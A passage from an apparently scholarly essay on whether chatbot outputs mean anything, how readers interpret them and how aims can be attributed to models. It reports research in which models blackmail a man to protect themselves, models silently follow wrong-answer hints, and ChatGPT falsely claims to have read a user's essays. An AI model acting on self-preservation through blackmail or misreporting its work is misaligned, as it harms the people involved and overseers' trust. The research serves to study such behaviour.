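Other critics thought the forum's question was too narrow. Many opponents of chatbots rely on a 2021 paper on the dangers of "stochastic parrots" by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which argues that language rests on communicative intent and that readers of a model's text supply the meaning themselves. Underwood (2021) agreed that the research was taking a dangerous direction, but objected that this definition of meaning leaves out much of what language does. His forum piece, *The Empirical Triumph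 of Theory*, argues that the success of language models supports theories in which meaning belongs to a whole culture before it belongs to any speaker. He found it ironic that humanists trained on such theories now opposed them. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, is more cautious and argues that a model's calculation of meaning has a fundamentally different place in our world from our own, even when the two look alike.

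The success Underwood points to shows that patterns across a culture are enough to produce fluent text. Knapp and Michaels could accept this as an explanation of why the imitation is so good. But a wave spelling out Wordsworth on their beach would be so unlikely that we would suspect a hoaxer, whereas a chatbot reliably writes readable English because people wrote meaningful English first. Knapp and Michaels allowed only an agent or an accident, and the chatbot's text is not obviously the product of either.

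### The argument that outputs are meaningless

The most careful recent case for the intentional side comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In outline it runs:

1. Words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have those intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

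They support the claim about intentions with examples of a speaker called Sita. She sees something caught in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Most people, they think, would call what she said false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because Sita meant the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to hear it the other way. If she instead knew that it was one kind of bat or the other but not which, it would be odd for her to say the sentence at all.

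Ambiguous words are only a small part of the problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", the glasses and the wearing could each belong to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" is true if Malik is 130 centimetres tall and the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. (Hattiangadi and Schoubye got the average height of a five-year-old from ChatGPT, and they say so.)

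A critic might reply that a plain sentence could have a meaning without an intention, because intentions are needed only to settle unclear cases. They answer that marks and sounds get their meanings only from conventions, which differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about the back of a car in British English. Something has to determine which English a speaker is using, and they think it is her intention. Her intention is not enough on its own, because she cannot expect listeners in Toronto to think of a car when she says the sentence. She also does not have to put her intention into words. Sita intends the animal, in the sense they need, if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

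The claim that models lack such intentions rests on how they work. The program that splits text into tokens does so by how often characters occur together, without regard to which pieces carry meaning. It gives "bat" the same code whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. The same type of network can process images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its numbers marks them as language. The model is trained to predict tokens. Sita may choose among several phrasings that all mean the same thing, whereas a model draws from tokens that can lead to incompatible answers, as "Binoculars" and "A" did for the parent.

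This second part of the argument is weaker than the first. A token's code is the same only at the start of the calculation. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that the layers of a modern model replace each word's fixed list of numbers with one that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has a different list near "river" than near "loan". This does not show that the model intends anything. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an internal representation of the animal that explains why the model produced the word, and looking at the tokeniser cannot rule that out.

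They also have to explain why people find chatbots so useful if the outputs mean nothing. They borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a sentence. If the trail read "A bat is stuck in the window", a reader would automatically think of one kind of bat but, if pressed, would agree that the ant had said nothing. The reader had been pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the meaning read into the trail "ersatz" meaning.

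People do the same with chatbots, and often benefit. Asked whether any mammals can fly, a chatbot may answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about which kind of bat this means, but the reader has good reason to think of the animal, because that reading is relevant and likely to teach her something true. If she thought of sports equipment, she would have chosen a reading poorly, but she would not have misunderstood the chatbot. They leave open exactly how we gain knowledge this way, since they hold that a chatbot's answer cannot count as testimony.

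### Borrowed meaning

Several philosophers deny that each use of a word needs an intention of this kind. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) use the example of Lucy, who had never heard of Giuseppe Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false, but she says it about Peano. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who already used it for him. A language model also picks up its words from people who used them meaningfully, so Mandelkern and Linzen argue that its words refer to the same things.

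Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a point from Saul Kripke, on whose work the Lucy example depends. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I got the name from the community but no longer use it for the emperor. Kripke thought the difference depends on whether I intend to keep the old reference. Mandelkern and Linzen expected this objection and say that any such intention must be very light, little more than an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit they have no clear argument that models can have this intention, but they see none that models cannot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even if a model did have it, we could not tell from its membership in a community which bat is in the window.

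So deference may give "eyepiece" and "telescope" a meaning in the parent's sentence, but it does not settle what "it" refers to. This limit is less serious than Hattiangadi and Schoubye suggest, because they aim to show that *all* outputs are meaningless, and a chatbot that can refer to Peano is a counterexample.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a system's word stands for whatever was the main causal source of the information the system associates with it, so no intention is needed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. Under this rule, if a famous boxer were the main source of what a model has stored under the name, a chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to using the causal rule alone. By 2025 Cappelen and Dever were making the much stronger claim that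 ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent, with beliefs and desires, and means what it says, which rejects the premise that the system has no intentions.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald offer a more modest alternative, comparing a model to a photocopier, whose copies have meaning although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson meant, but only because the machine preserves her text, whereas a chatbot's answer is usually not a copy of anything. The two also imagine a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If text in that language had the same statistics as English text, a model would learn the same weights from it, so meaning can have played no part in its training.

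People write "eyepiece" near "lens" and "focus" because of what the words mean, and they would write different sentences if the meanings changed. Grindrod argues more generally that meanings affect where words occur, so a model that learns these patterns may also be learning something about the meanings.

### Conventions that need no fresh intention

Grindrod also thinks that the debate should look to theories of language, rather than ask, as many philosophers do, whether a model's internal states are about the world in the way that thoughts are. He doubts that they are in a model that has only learned to predict text. He agrees with Emma Borg that intentions may have been needed to set up a convention without being needed every time someone follows it.

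Grindrod works this out with two theories. One is from Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who deal directly with a named thing, and can add to what the community knows about it, from people who only use the name. Everyone alive today only uses the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod suggests that models are in the same position with everything they name. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so his version differs from Evans's own theory.

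The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains a word's meaning by what the word does for speakers and listeners and how that has kept it in use. An ant that traces a word does so by coincidence, whereas a model reproduces the word because its training picked up on the circumstances in which people found it useful. Grindrod does not extend this to a simple program that picks each word from the one before it, because such a program's analysis is too shallow to capture why people use the word. That may be right, but it leaves no sharp line between such a program and a chatbot.

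Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, start from three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots' words are meaningful, words need communicative intentions to be meaningful, and chatbots have no such intentions. Bender and her colleagues reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever now reject the third. Stone and Stojnić accept the first and third and reject the second, for people as well as machines.

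Stone and Stojnić use a conversation the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them, told her it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had not written, but it had not opened the essays. Stone and Stojnić argue that we can call these statements false only if we accept that they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the statements *would* be false if a person had made them. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and they worry that the same reasoning would make the meaning of much human speech an illusion too.

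Slips of the tongue and misdirected messages are evidence that words can have a meaning their producer did not intend. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead of "cats". Her answer is wrong and she loses the point, although she never intended to use that word. Or suppose a doctor sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was meant for the doctor's child. If the nurse then carries out a test on a patient, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed the instructions.

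On their account, the process that selected a sound or mark makes it a particular word. A speaker's mind stores "racket" the tennis equipment and "racket" the noise as separate entries, the first with a history going back to Arabic and the second to Middle English. A sentence contains whichever word the speaker's mind selected, even if she selected it by mistake. Sita's mind selected the word for the animal, so her sentence is false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say. Their example therefore does not favour intentions over selection, while the quiz answer favours selection.

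Stone and Stojnić think that models select words in a similar enough way. In training, some uses of "racket" move towards "serve" and "fault", and others towards "din" and "banging", until the model has in effect separated the two words. Nothing comparable happens in a wave. The evidence they cite for separate word senses includes studies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. If a chatbot writes "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", on their account it has used one of the two words, but which one depends on what happened inside the model, and the makers may not know.

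They treat pronouns as a matter of grammar. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" has two readings. If Liz poked someone because of the tickling, "him" is Phil. If the sentence compares two similar actions, "him" is Stanley. A reader may not know which structure the sentence has, but each structure determines whom "him" refers to, regardless of the speaker's intentions. They say chatbots need only produce words in accordance with these conventions, as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

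### Which parcel to post

The parent still has two parcels and one ambiguous sentence. Applied to it, the positions come out as follows.

| Position | What "it" means | What the parent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wimsatt and Beardsley | In a practical message, what the writer intended | Look for an intention, though there may be none |
| Barthes and Gunkel | What the reader makes of it | Choose a reading |
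| Knapp and Michaels | Nothing, since the marks are not words | Ask a person, such as someone at the shop |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing, but one can pretend | Take the most useful reading and check it |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The nouns refer as usual, but "it" is left open | Ask for the sentence again with a noun |
| Cappelen and Dever in 2025 | What the chatbot meant | Ask the chatbot, as one would a friend |
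| Grindrod | Perhaps what the rest of the conversation settles | Ask a follow-up question before posting anything |
| Stone and Stojnić | Probably the eyepiece, by the rules of English | Read it as one would a person's sentence |

Grindrod's entry comes from a proposal by Eliot Michaelson, which Grindrod mentions as a possible addition to his own view. Michaelson holds that what happens after an utterance can help determine what a word in it referred to. If the parent asks which item to return and the chatbot names the eyepiece, that reply may help make "it" refer to the eyepiece. On Stone and Stojnić's view, the reply could be useful but could not change what the earlier sentence meant.

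The grammatical reading also has a difficulty. "If the baby won't drink cold milk, heat it" has much the same structure as the chatbot's sentence, yet "it" plainly refers to the milk and not to the subject, the baby. Readers seem to rely on what they know about babies. Stone and Stojnić can reply that several rules interact, and they do not claim to have worked out every case, but the parent would be unwise to rely only on the position of the word "eyepiece".

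Most of these positions give the same practical advice, which is to check and then return the cheap part. They differ over what to say if the parent sends back the telescope by mistake. According to Stone and Stojnić, the parent may have misread a sentence of English, while according to Cappelen and Dever, the parent may have misunderstood the chatbot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that there was nothing to misunderstand and that the parent only guessed badly about which reading would help.

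Stone and Stojnić mock the idea that chatbots should avoid pronouns because they lack the intentions to back them up. In Guinzburg's conversation, replacing "them" with a noun would not have made the false excuse any more honest. A noun would have helped the parent, whose problem was different.

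## How readers interpret an output when no author can be asked

Suppose a historian finds a letter that an optician wrote to a customer in 1894, and it contains the sentence that puzzled the parent: "If the eyepiece does not fit the telescope, send it back." The optician is dead, but the historian has many ways to work out what he meant. She assumes that he wanted his customer to do something sensible. She reads the rest of the letter, and if he mentions sending the eyepiece on approval, she takes "it" to mean the eyepiece. She can also look for his drafts and order book, and find out how opticians of the time handled returns.

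Hermeneutics is the theory and practice of this kind of work. For centuries it dealt mainly with the Bible, until Friedrich Schleiermacher extended it to almost any written text in the early nineteenth century (Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela, 2022, *The Hermeneutics of Computer-Generated Texts*). Its best-known idea is the *hermeneutic circle*. We understand a word from the sentence around it, and the sentence from its words. The same is true of a sentence and the letter it appears in, or a letter and the trade it belongs to. A reader starts with a guess about the whole, uses it to interpret the parts, and changes the guess when a part does not fit. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey told his students that an interpreter "operates with hypotheses".

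### What carries over from letters

Moving between part and whole works about as well for a chatbot's answer as for a letter. If the parent had mentioned earlier in the conversation that the shop takes back accessories, this would favour the eyepiece, and the model did compute its answer partly from those earlier messages. In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) also see the circle inside the model, in attention, the step in which the network adjusts the numbers for one token in the light of others. The comparison is loose because, in a typical chatbot, a token's numbers do not draw on later tokens. The end of a sentence therefore cannot change what the network has already computed for the beginning, whereas a person can go back and reread the beginning.

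Assuming a purpose is riskier. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer observed that we take what a letter tells us as true until something forces us to think otherwise. Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela reprint a fantasy story by the early model GPT-2, in which the dwarf Gimli has been "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". In a novel, we would look for the point of this contradiction. Perhaps Gimli is boasting, or the narrator is unreliable. With GPT-2, the most likely explanation is that the program failed to keep the story consistent. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, so readers get fewer warnings that there may be no point to find.

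Readers cannot settle what a chatbot's output means by asking the chatbot, because its answer is only more text to interpret. Examining how the output was produced seems more promising at first. Some literary scholars study manuscripts and letters to see how a work took shape, and Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela suggest that this could be easier with machines because a computation leaves traces. They write that one could, in principle, point to the training data and the steps responsible for particular words.

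Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela's own experiment gives little support to this hope. They trained a small version of GPT-2 further on 32 works about hermeneutics and related subjects, totaling about 540,000 words. The resulting model wrote passages about authors and readers, one of which credits the French novelist Raymond Queneau with Virgil's *Aeneid*. They had chosen all 32 works themselves, but they judged it impossible to determine precisely which parts of a passage came from which work. The parent's chatbot learned from a far larger collection.

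Readers can still make partial use of the historian's last resource, the period. For a model, the period is the writing it trained on, its later training and its hidden instructions. Someone who knows that amateur astronomers often recommend binoculars to beginners has a good idea where the parent's advice ultimately came from. *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI* (Demichelis, 2024) makes the same point about prejudice, quoting the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's remark that even the nonsense algorithms produce tends to follow historical prejudices. This background helps explain what a model is likely to write in general, but rarely why it wrote a particular sentence.

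### The author a reader supplies

Henrickson uses the term *hermeneutic contract* for the assumption that an author has produced a text that is meaningful and relevant to its reader. She describes the contract as a meeting place between author and reader, but the reader decides where it is. People therefore keep making this assumption even when a text has no author.

The parent who was advised to leave the telescope for next year probably pictures an adviser who knows what ten-year-olds are like and worries that this one will get bored. But the answer gave no reason for waiting. The parent supplied that reason, and someone short of money might have supplied a different one. The idea of the contract helps readers notice how much of an interpretation is their own. There are limits to what readers can supply, however. Nobody would take the advice to be about opera glasses because, as the literary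 critic Stanley Fish argued, people who share a language also share rules that make only some readings available.

The parent cannot use the contract to work out which reading is right, because readers imagine an author behind bad text as readily as behind good text. Henrickson and Meroño Peñuela accept this and let readers decide how much weight to give to intention.

The idea also fits texts better than other outputs. A hiring program may produce only the word "rejected", and the applicant will want to know what it does to the application more than what it means. Nayed starts from this question of what an output does in *Towards an Operational Hermeneutics of AI Artifacts*, published by the think tank Kalam Research & Media. He treats a text as something like a machine, whose parts assert, direct, promise, express feelings or, like "rejected", bring about a new state of affairs. He names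 four ways people engage with such a text.

| Mode | What happens | With the telescope answer |
|---|---|---|
| Actuating | The output works on the reader | The parent feels relieved and stops looking at telescopes |
| Manipulating | The reader works on the output | The parent rewords the question or edits the answer |
| Utilizing | The reader uses the output for another task | The parent forwards it to the grandparents, who are paying |
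| Actualizing | The reader carries out what the output contains, or the output changes what the reader wants | The parent buys binoculars, or the family takes up birdwatching |

Nayed describes the last mode, actualizing, in two ways. At first, it means realising one's own project by performing the operations in the text, as when a developer builds AI-written code into an application. Later, it means that the text transforms the reader's project. The reader is in charge in the first case but not obviously in the second, so the scheme would be clearer with five modes.

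Still, Nayed's scheme covers decisions, images and code, which the hermeneutic contract handles awkwardly, and it places responsibility for their effects with the people who obtain, deploy and evaluate them. His account of where an output's purpose comes from is less convincing. He defines an operational artifact as something people deliberately arranged to fulfil a purpose, with the author's intention built into the design, but nobody arranged the binoculars answer. Nayed replies that the model's probabilities and training goals amount to an "embedded intention", although he grants that its procedures are opaque even to their creators. Finding that intention would then mean finding out what the weights do, which the makers could not tell us.

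Kommers and colleagues are more concerned with how to test AI systems. They are a large group from the humanities and computing, including Underwood and Bunz, whose views on meaning came up earlier. They argue that marking answers right or wrong suits well-defined tasks but not a poem or a letter of condolence, whose meaning depends on context and allows several valid readings that may conflict. They propose three principles:

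- Tests should run over several prompts or exchanges, because a score from a single prompt is unreliable.
- They should include the people who use a system as well as the system.
- They should measure the cultural context as well as the output.

One study they cite found that behaviour that makes a chatbot seem human, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after several turns. Another compares social norms among Chinese and American viewers of AI-generated videos. Tests like these could show that the binoculars advice seems thoughtful to one group of parents and mean to another. Henrickson's contract and Nayed's four modes would not produce such a finding, because neither includes a way to collect evidence from many readers.

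### Use and cause

The parent can learn from all this how people interpret an output and how it affects them, but very little about why the model produced it. Two people could interpret the binoculars advice and act on it in the same way without knowing whether the model would have answered differently for an older child.

Dilthey had a distinction for this, which Demichelis illustrates with a castle. One can *explain* how workers built it, with what materials and techniques. To *understand* it is to know why its builders wanted a castle there at that time. Demichelis thinks AI brings the two closer together. He allows that a chatbot interprets, since it has to make something of a brief request in ordinary language. But he denies that it understands, because understanding takes imagination and a feeling, like that of a pupil who has recited a lesson for weeks and suddenly gets it. (He does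 not show that the feeling is necessary, and people sometimes have it when they are wrong.)

Dilthey's distinction between understanding and explanation is hard to apply to the model's own output. Understanding the castle means finding its builders' reasons. If no builder had a reason for the binoculars, we can understand why people made the chatbot and why the parent consulted it, but we seem able only to explain the answer itself, and interpretive methods were designed for understanding.

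In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024), Demichelis argues that we should give up hope of a full explanation. He borrows a story from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist among people whose language she does not know sees one of them point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word may mean the rabbit, its ears or the animal in a certain position, and pointing cannot settle which. A network that learns from labelled photographs is in the same situation. If every wolf in its training photos stands in snow, it may attach "wolf" to the snow. Demichelis also draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word gets its meaning from its use in particular situations, without a rule that fixes every application. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask why a given unit in a network yields a given value, and that the machine's results "have more to tell us than its mechanisms".

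His own example shows why this goes too far. Someone who discovers that the program responds to snow has found an important cause, since the program may label a husky on snow a wolf. Someone who only watched it label snowy wolves correctly would not have found this. Demichelis describes a technique called LIME, which estimates how the presence or absence of particular pixels or words contributed to a result. He is right that such estimates are partial, but a partial explanation can still answer a reader's question. We can learn that the network relies on snow without knowing every rule by which it uses "wolf".

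He also passes on Fabio Paglieri's suggestion to ask who gains from a system. The parent could check whether the chatbot's owner earns money from telescope sales. This too is a question about causes, and answering it requires no knowledge of networks.

### Asking fifty times

The parent can ask the chatbot the same question as often as it allows, whereas the historian cannot have the optician write his letter again. A reader of AI outputs can therefore treat the answer on the screen as one sample and study the range of answers the model would give.

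Here is an invented example. The parent asks which telescope to buy for a ten-year-old in 50 separate conversations, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. In 34 of them the chatbot recommends binoculars first. The rate is 34/50, or 0.68. Since 50 answers are only a sample, the underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A common approximation for the 95 per cent interval is

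rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs)

This gives 0.68 ± 0.13. So binoculars are probably the model's usual advice, although the parent would have received different advice in roughly one conversation out of three. The rate can be well above the 0.35 probability we gave earlier for "Binoculars" as the first word, because an answer that starts with "A" may continue "pair of binoculars".

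Next, the parent changes the question one detail at a time. In one version the child is fourteen. In another the child is still ten, but the parent adds "please".

| Question | Binoculars, out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old | 34 | 0.68 | 0.55 to 0.81 |
| Fourteen-year-old | 19 | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| Ten-year-old, with "please" | 31 | 0.62 | 0.49 to 0.75 |

Age lowers the rate by 0.30, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.49. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The word "please" lowers the rate by 0.06, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.25, so the word may have no effect. The parent would need around 500 runs of each version to tell a difference of 0.06 from none.

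This is evidence about causes, which close reading could not have provided. It rules out that the model repeats the same tip whatever the child's age. But the model may only have picked up a link between younger children and binoculars from astronomy pages, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a child's patience. The parent could test this further by describing the child as unusually patient and keeping the age the same. Even then, different internal procedures can give identical answers to every question anyone tries, as two of the tiny networks did earlier.

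The parent also has to decide beforehand whether "binoculars or a small reflector" counts as recommending binoculars. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations may not give independent answers, and the company can change the model or its hidden instructions partway through. If the operator has set the temperature to zero, 50 nearly identical answers show only that the program was not drawing at random, so varying the wording is a better test. Agreement among the answers also doesn't show that the advice is good.

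Rerunning the question also helps with the two parcels. If the parent asks 50 more times and is told in 47 of the answers to return the eyepiece, they know what to post, though philosophers could still disagree about what "it" meant in the first answer.

### Rerunning a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It resembles the kind of draft literary scholars would want to have. However, the model samples this text token by token, as it does the answer, so another run may reach the same answer by a different route. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is not enough to show what caused an answer. They keep the beginning of a chain, have the model generate the rest many times, and compare the outcomes.

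They first applied it to a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they collected 20 chains that led to blackmail and generated 100 new continuations at every sentence. Another model judged how each continuation ended. They estimated what a sentence contributed by comparing the endings that followed it with those that followed when the model wrote something different at that point.

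The simple comparison can mislead, because a model that skips a point may make it a few sentences later. So Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the point no longer appeared anywhere in the chain, and counted the rounds. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. The effect was 0.001 to 0.003, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of outcomes have the same probabilities. A change from 50 to 53 per cent in a two-way choice comes to about 0.002. Removing sentences in which the model planned what to do had larger effects.

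Macar and colleagues conclude that the remarks about survival look more like rationalisations than causes, and that this casts doubt on self-preservation as the driver of the blackmail. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less so because the threat to the model stayed in the prompt throughout and could have influenced the choice without appearing in any sentence about survival. Researchers could test this by removing the threat and running the scenario again, as the parent did with the child's age.

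They next tested what a sentence does by writing a new one into the chain by hand, expressing, for instance, doubt or an ethical concern. These handwritten sentences had effects close to zero on average, as did sentences from other models or from the same model in a different context. The models often ignored such sentences or soon wrote over them. When the researchers instead had the model produce many candidates at that point and kept one that expressed doubt, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail stopped completely. Someone who tested a model only with handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that its reasoning has no influence on its answer. A sentence the model wrote itself may contain more than the doubt it was chosen for, though, so some of the larger effect could come from the rest of its content.

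The experiment on hints shows that a hint can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. Then they removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 endings each time.

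The more of the chain Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, even though it no longer had the hint. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". With a hint, the word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, appeared 30 per cent less often. A careful reader of one chain would be unlikely to notice that a word was missing.

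They also studied a small model that decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job. Each résumé appeared under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. They selected eight cases in which the decision varied from run to run, generated 500 chains for each résumé and name, and grouped similar sentences. The effect of a group of sentences was the average of

(chance of "yes" just after the sentence) − (chance of "yes" just before it)

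Sentences that called the candidate overqualified strongly favoured rejection. Mentioning something unrelated to the job, such as that the candidate was bilingual, often counted against them as well. The analysis also compared how often each kind of sentence came up under different names, because a name could affect the decision this way without being mentioned. But the method only works if the decisions vary. If a model rejected the same applicant 500 times out of 500, there would be no acceptances to compare with the rejections.

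*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) refines earlier measurements by defining a step's importance as its *advantage*, or how much the step changes the expected result. The result can be scored by whether the final answer is correct or by whether it matches the model's original answer. Suppose a sentence about children's patience raises the chance that the model recommends binoculars from 0.50 to 0.80. If we want to know why the model recommended binoculars, the sentence's advantage is 0.30. If we want to know whether the sentence improved the advice, and a telescope would have suited this child better, its advantage is negative.

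Repeated sampling is also noisy, as the parent's experiment with "please" showed. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid some of the noise by keeping one response fixed and changing only the prompt. At every token of that response, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to the next token under the old prompt and the new one. For the parent, changing the age might lower the probability of "binoculars" and leave most other words as they were, which would show where in the answer the age made a difference. The paper applies this approach to two models to study how a suggestion affects reasoning that never acknowledges it. The comparison requires access to the probabilities, and the full method also changes values inside the network, so a parent who sees only the chatbot's text would have to keep counting answers.

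## Attributing beliefs and aims to the system

By asking fifty questions, the parent learned that the child's age changes the chatbot's advice, but not why. If a friend had given the same advice, we would say she thinks ten-year-olds lose patience with telescopes and wants to spare the family a wasted purchase. We explain people this way every day without knowing the state of their brains. An interpreter could try the same with a chatbot whose makers cannot explain how it produced its advice.

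### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that somebody built it for a purpose and that it works, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if the beliefs were true.

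In 1971 Dennett used the example of a chess computer. The best programs were already too complicated for their designers to predict their moves from the design. An opponent can predict them better by assuming that the computer knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win, and then looking for its strongest move.

Each stance rests on an assumption that can fail. The design stance assumes that a device works as designed. When an alarm clock doesn't ring, a repairer can open it and look at the gears. A chatbot's makers have no equally convenient way to investigate a failure, because they know little about its design beyond how it was trained. This is why even they are drawn to the intentional stance, which explains the system's behavior by attributing beliefs and aims to it.

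Attributing an aim to the chatbot is useful only if it predicts something new. If the chatbot wants to spare the family a wasted purchase, it should recommend binoculars less often when the parent mentions that the local library lends telescopes for free. If it is only repeating a tip from astronomy pages, mentioning the library should make little difference. The parent can check this with another fifty conversations.

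Dennett held that when predictions based on a thing's supposed beliefs and aims keep coming true across many situations, there is no further question of whether it really has beliefs. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds a version of this idea in both Dennett and the American philosopher Donald Davidson. Both suggest that our best judgement of what someone believes and wants, made under ideal conditions, must match what they do believe and want. Byrne calls this a "bold conjecture". If it is right, much depends on how the ideal interpreter reaches a judgement.

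### The principle of charity

Davidson asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker without a dictionary and without knowing what the speaker believes. He called this *radical interpretation*, and it continues Quine's story of the linguist and the rabbit. It is difficult because the sentences a person accepts depend on both what the words mean and what the person believes, and the interpreter knows neither. In one of Davidson's examples, we are watching a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and a companion admires it but calls it a "yawl". A yawl is a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may see the boat correctly and use "yawl" to mean ketch.

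Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assigns meanings and beliefs that make the speaker mostly consistent, and mostly right about the things around him, judged by what the interpreter believes is true. We interpret actions the same way, by looking for beliefs and aims that make most of what someone does reasonable. Davidson thought that if we could not find such an interpretation, we would have no reason to treat the speaker's sounds as speech.

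Charity still allows some strange interpretations. In *Reply to critics*, Williams discusses a "twisted" interpretation of a woman called Sally, which gets all her concepts wrong in such a way that the errors cancel out. For example, it might take "the telescope" in her thoughts to stand for the telescope's shadow, and "heavy" to stand for being the shadow of something heavy. If every object has exactly one shadow of its own, her thought that the telescope is heavy is true in the same circumstances as on the ordinary interpretation. Williams replies that twisted interpretations give our general concepts bizarre and unnatural objects. This seems right, but it means the interpreter must have some idea beforehand of which objects are natural for Sally to think about.

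It is less clear what we may assume about a chatbot beforehand. Davidson also set a high standard for having beliefs. Butterfill reports in *Awareness of belief* that Davidson thought one must understand that a belief may be false in order to have one. A chatbot could be easy to interpret and still not meet this standard.

### Opposite aims, identical behaviour

Ketches and yawls show that one remark can fit two combinations of meaning and belief. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved something similar about aims. They had in mind a machine that learns what humans want by watching them, but their proof doesn't depend on who is watching whom. It uses three objects:

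- A *policy*, π, says what the agent does in every situation.
- A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. It represents the agent's aim.
- A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It represents the agent's way of pursuing an aim, with all its biases and mistakes.

An explanation of the agent is a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the observed policy π, written p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so asking the chatbot more questions would not help.

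Suppose that the chatbot always recommends binoculars for a ten-year-old and a telescope for a fourteen-year-old. Let R be the aim that the child should still be stargazing next year, with these invented scores:

| Child | Binoculars | Telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fourteen | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At least three explanations fit the advice perfectly.

| Aim | Planner | Advice for a ten-year-old | Advice for a fourteen-year-old |
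|---|---|---|---|
| R: the child keeps up the hobby | Picks the highest score | Binoculars (0.8 against 0.3) | Telescope (0.7 against 0.4) |
| −R: the child gives up the hobby | Picks the lowest score | Binoculars (−0.8 against −0.3) | Telescope (−0.7 against −0.4) |
| None: every score is zero | Ignores the scores and gives a fixed answer for each age | Binoculars | Telescope |

A chatbot that wants children to give up astronomy but always chooses the worst way to achieve this behaves exactly like a good adviser. If we instead assume that the chatbot gives the same answers whatever its aim, we can attribute any aim to it. We could say, for example, that it wants to sell as many telescopes as possible and does it very badly.

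All these explanations predict the same answers, but the choice between them matters to anyone who acts on the supposed aim. A later version of the chatbot that kept its aim and became better at achieving it would give better advice if the aim were R, but would put children off astronomy if the aim were −R. Caution offers limited protection. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever someone does on the agent's behalf, there is a possible reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest loss that any choice could cause.

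### Why the simplest explanation is no help

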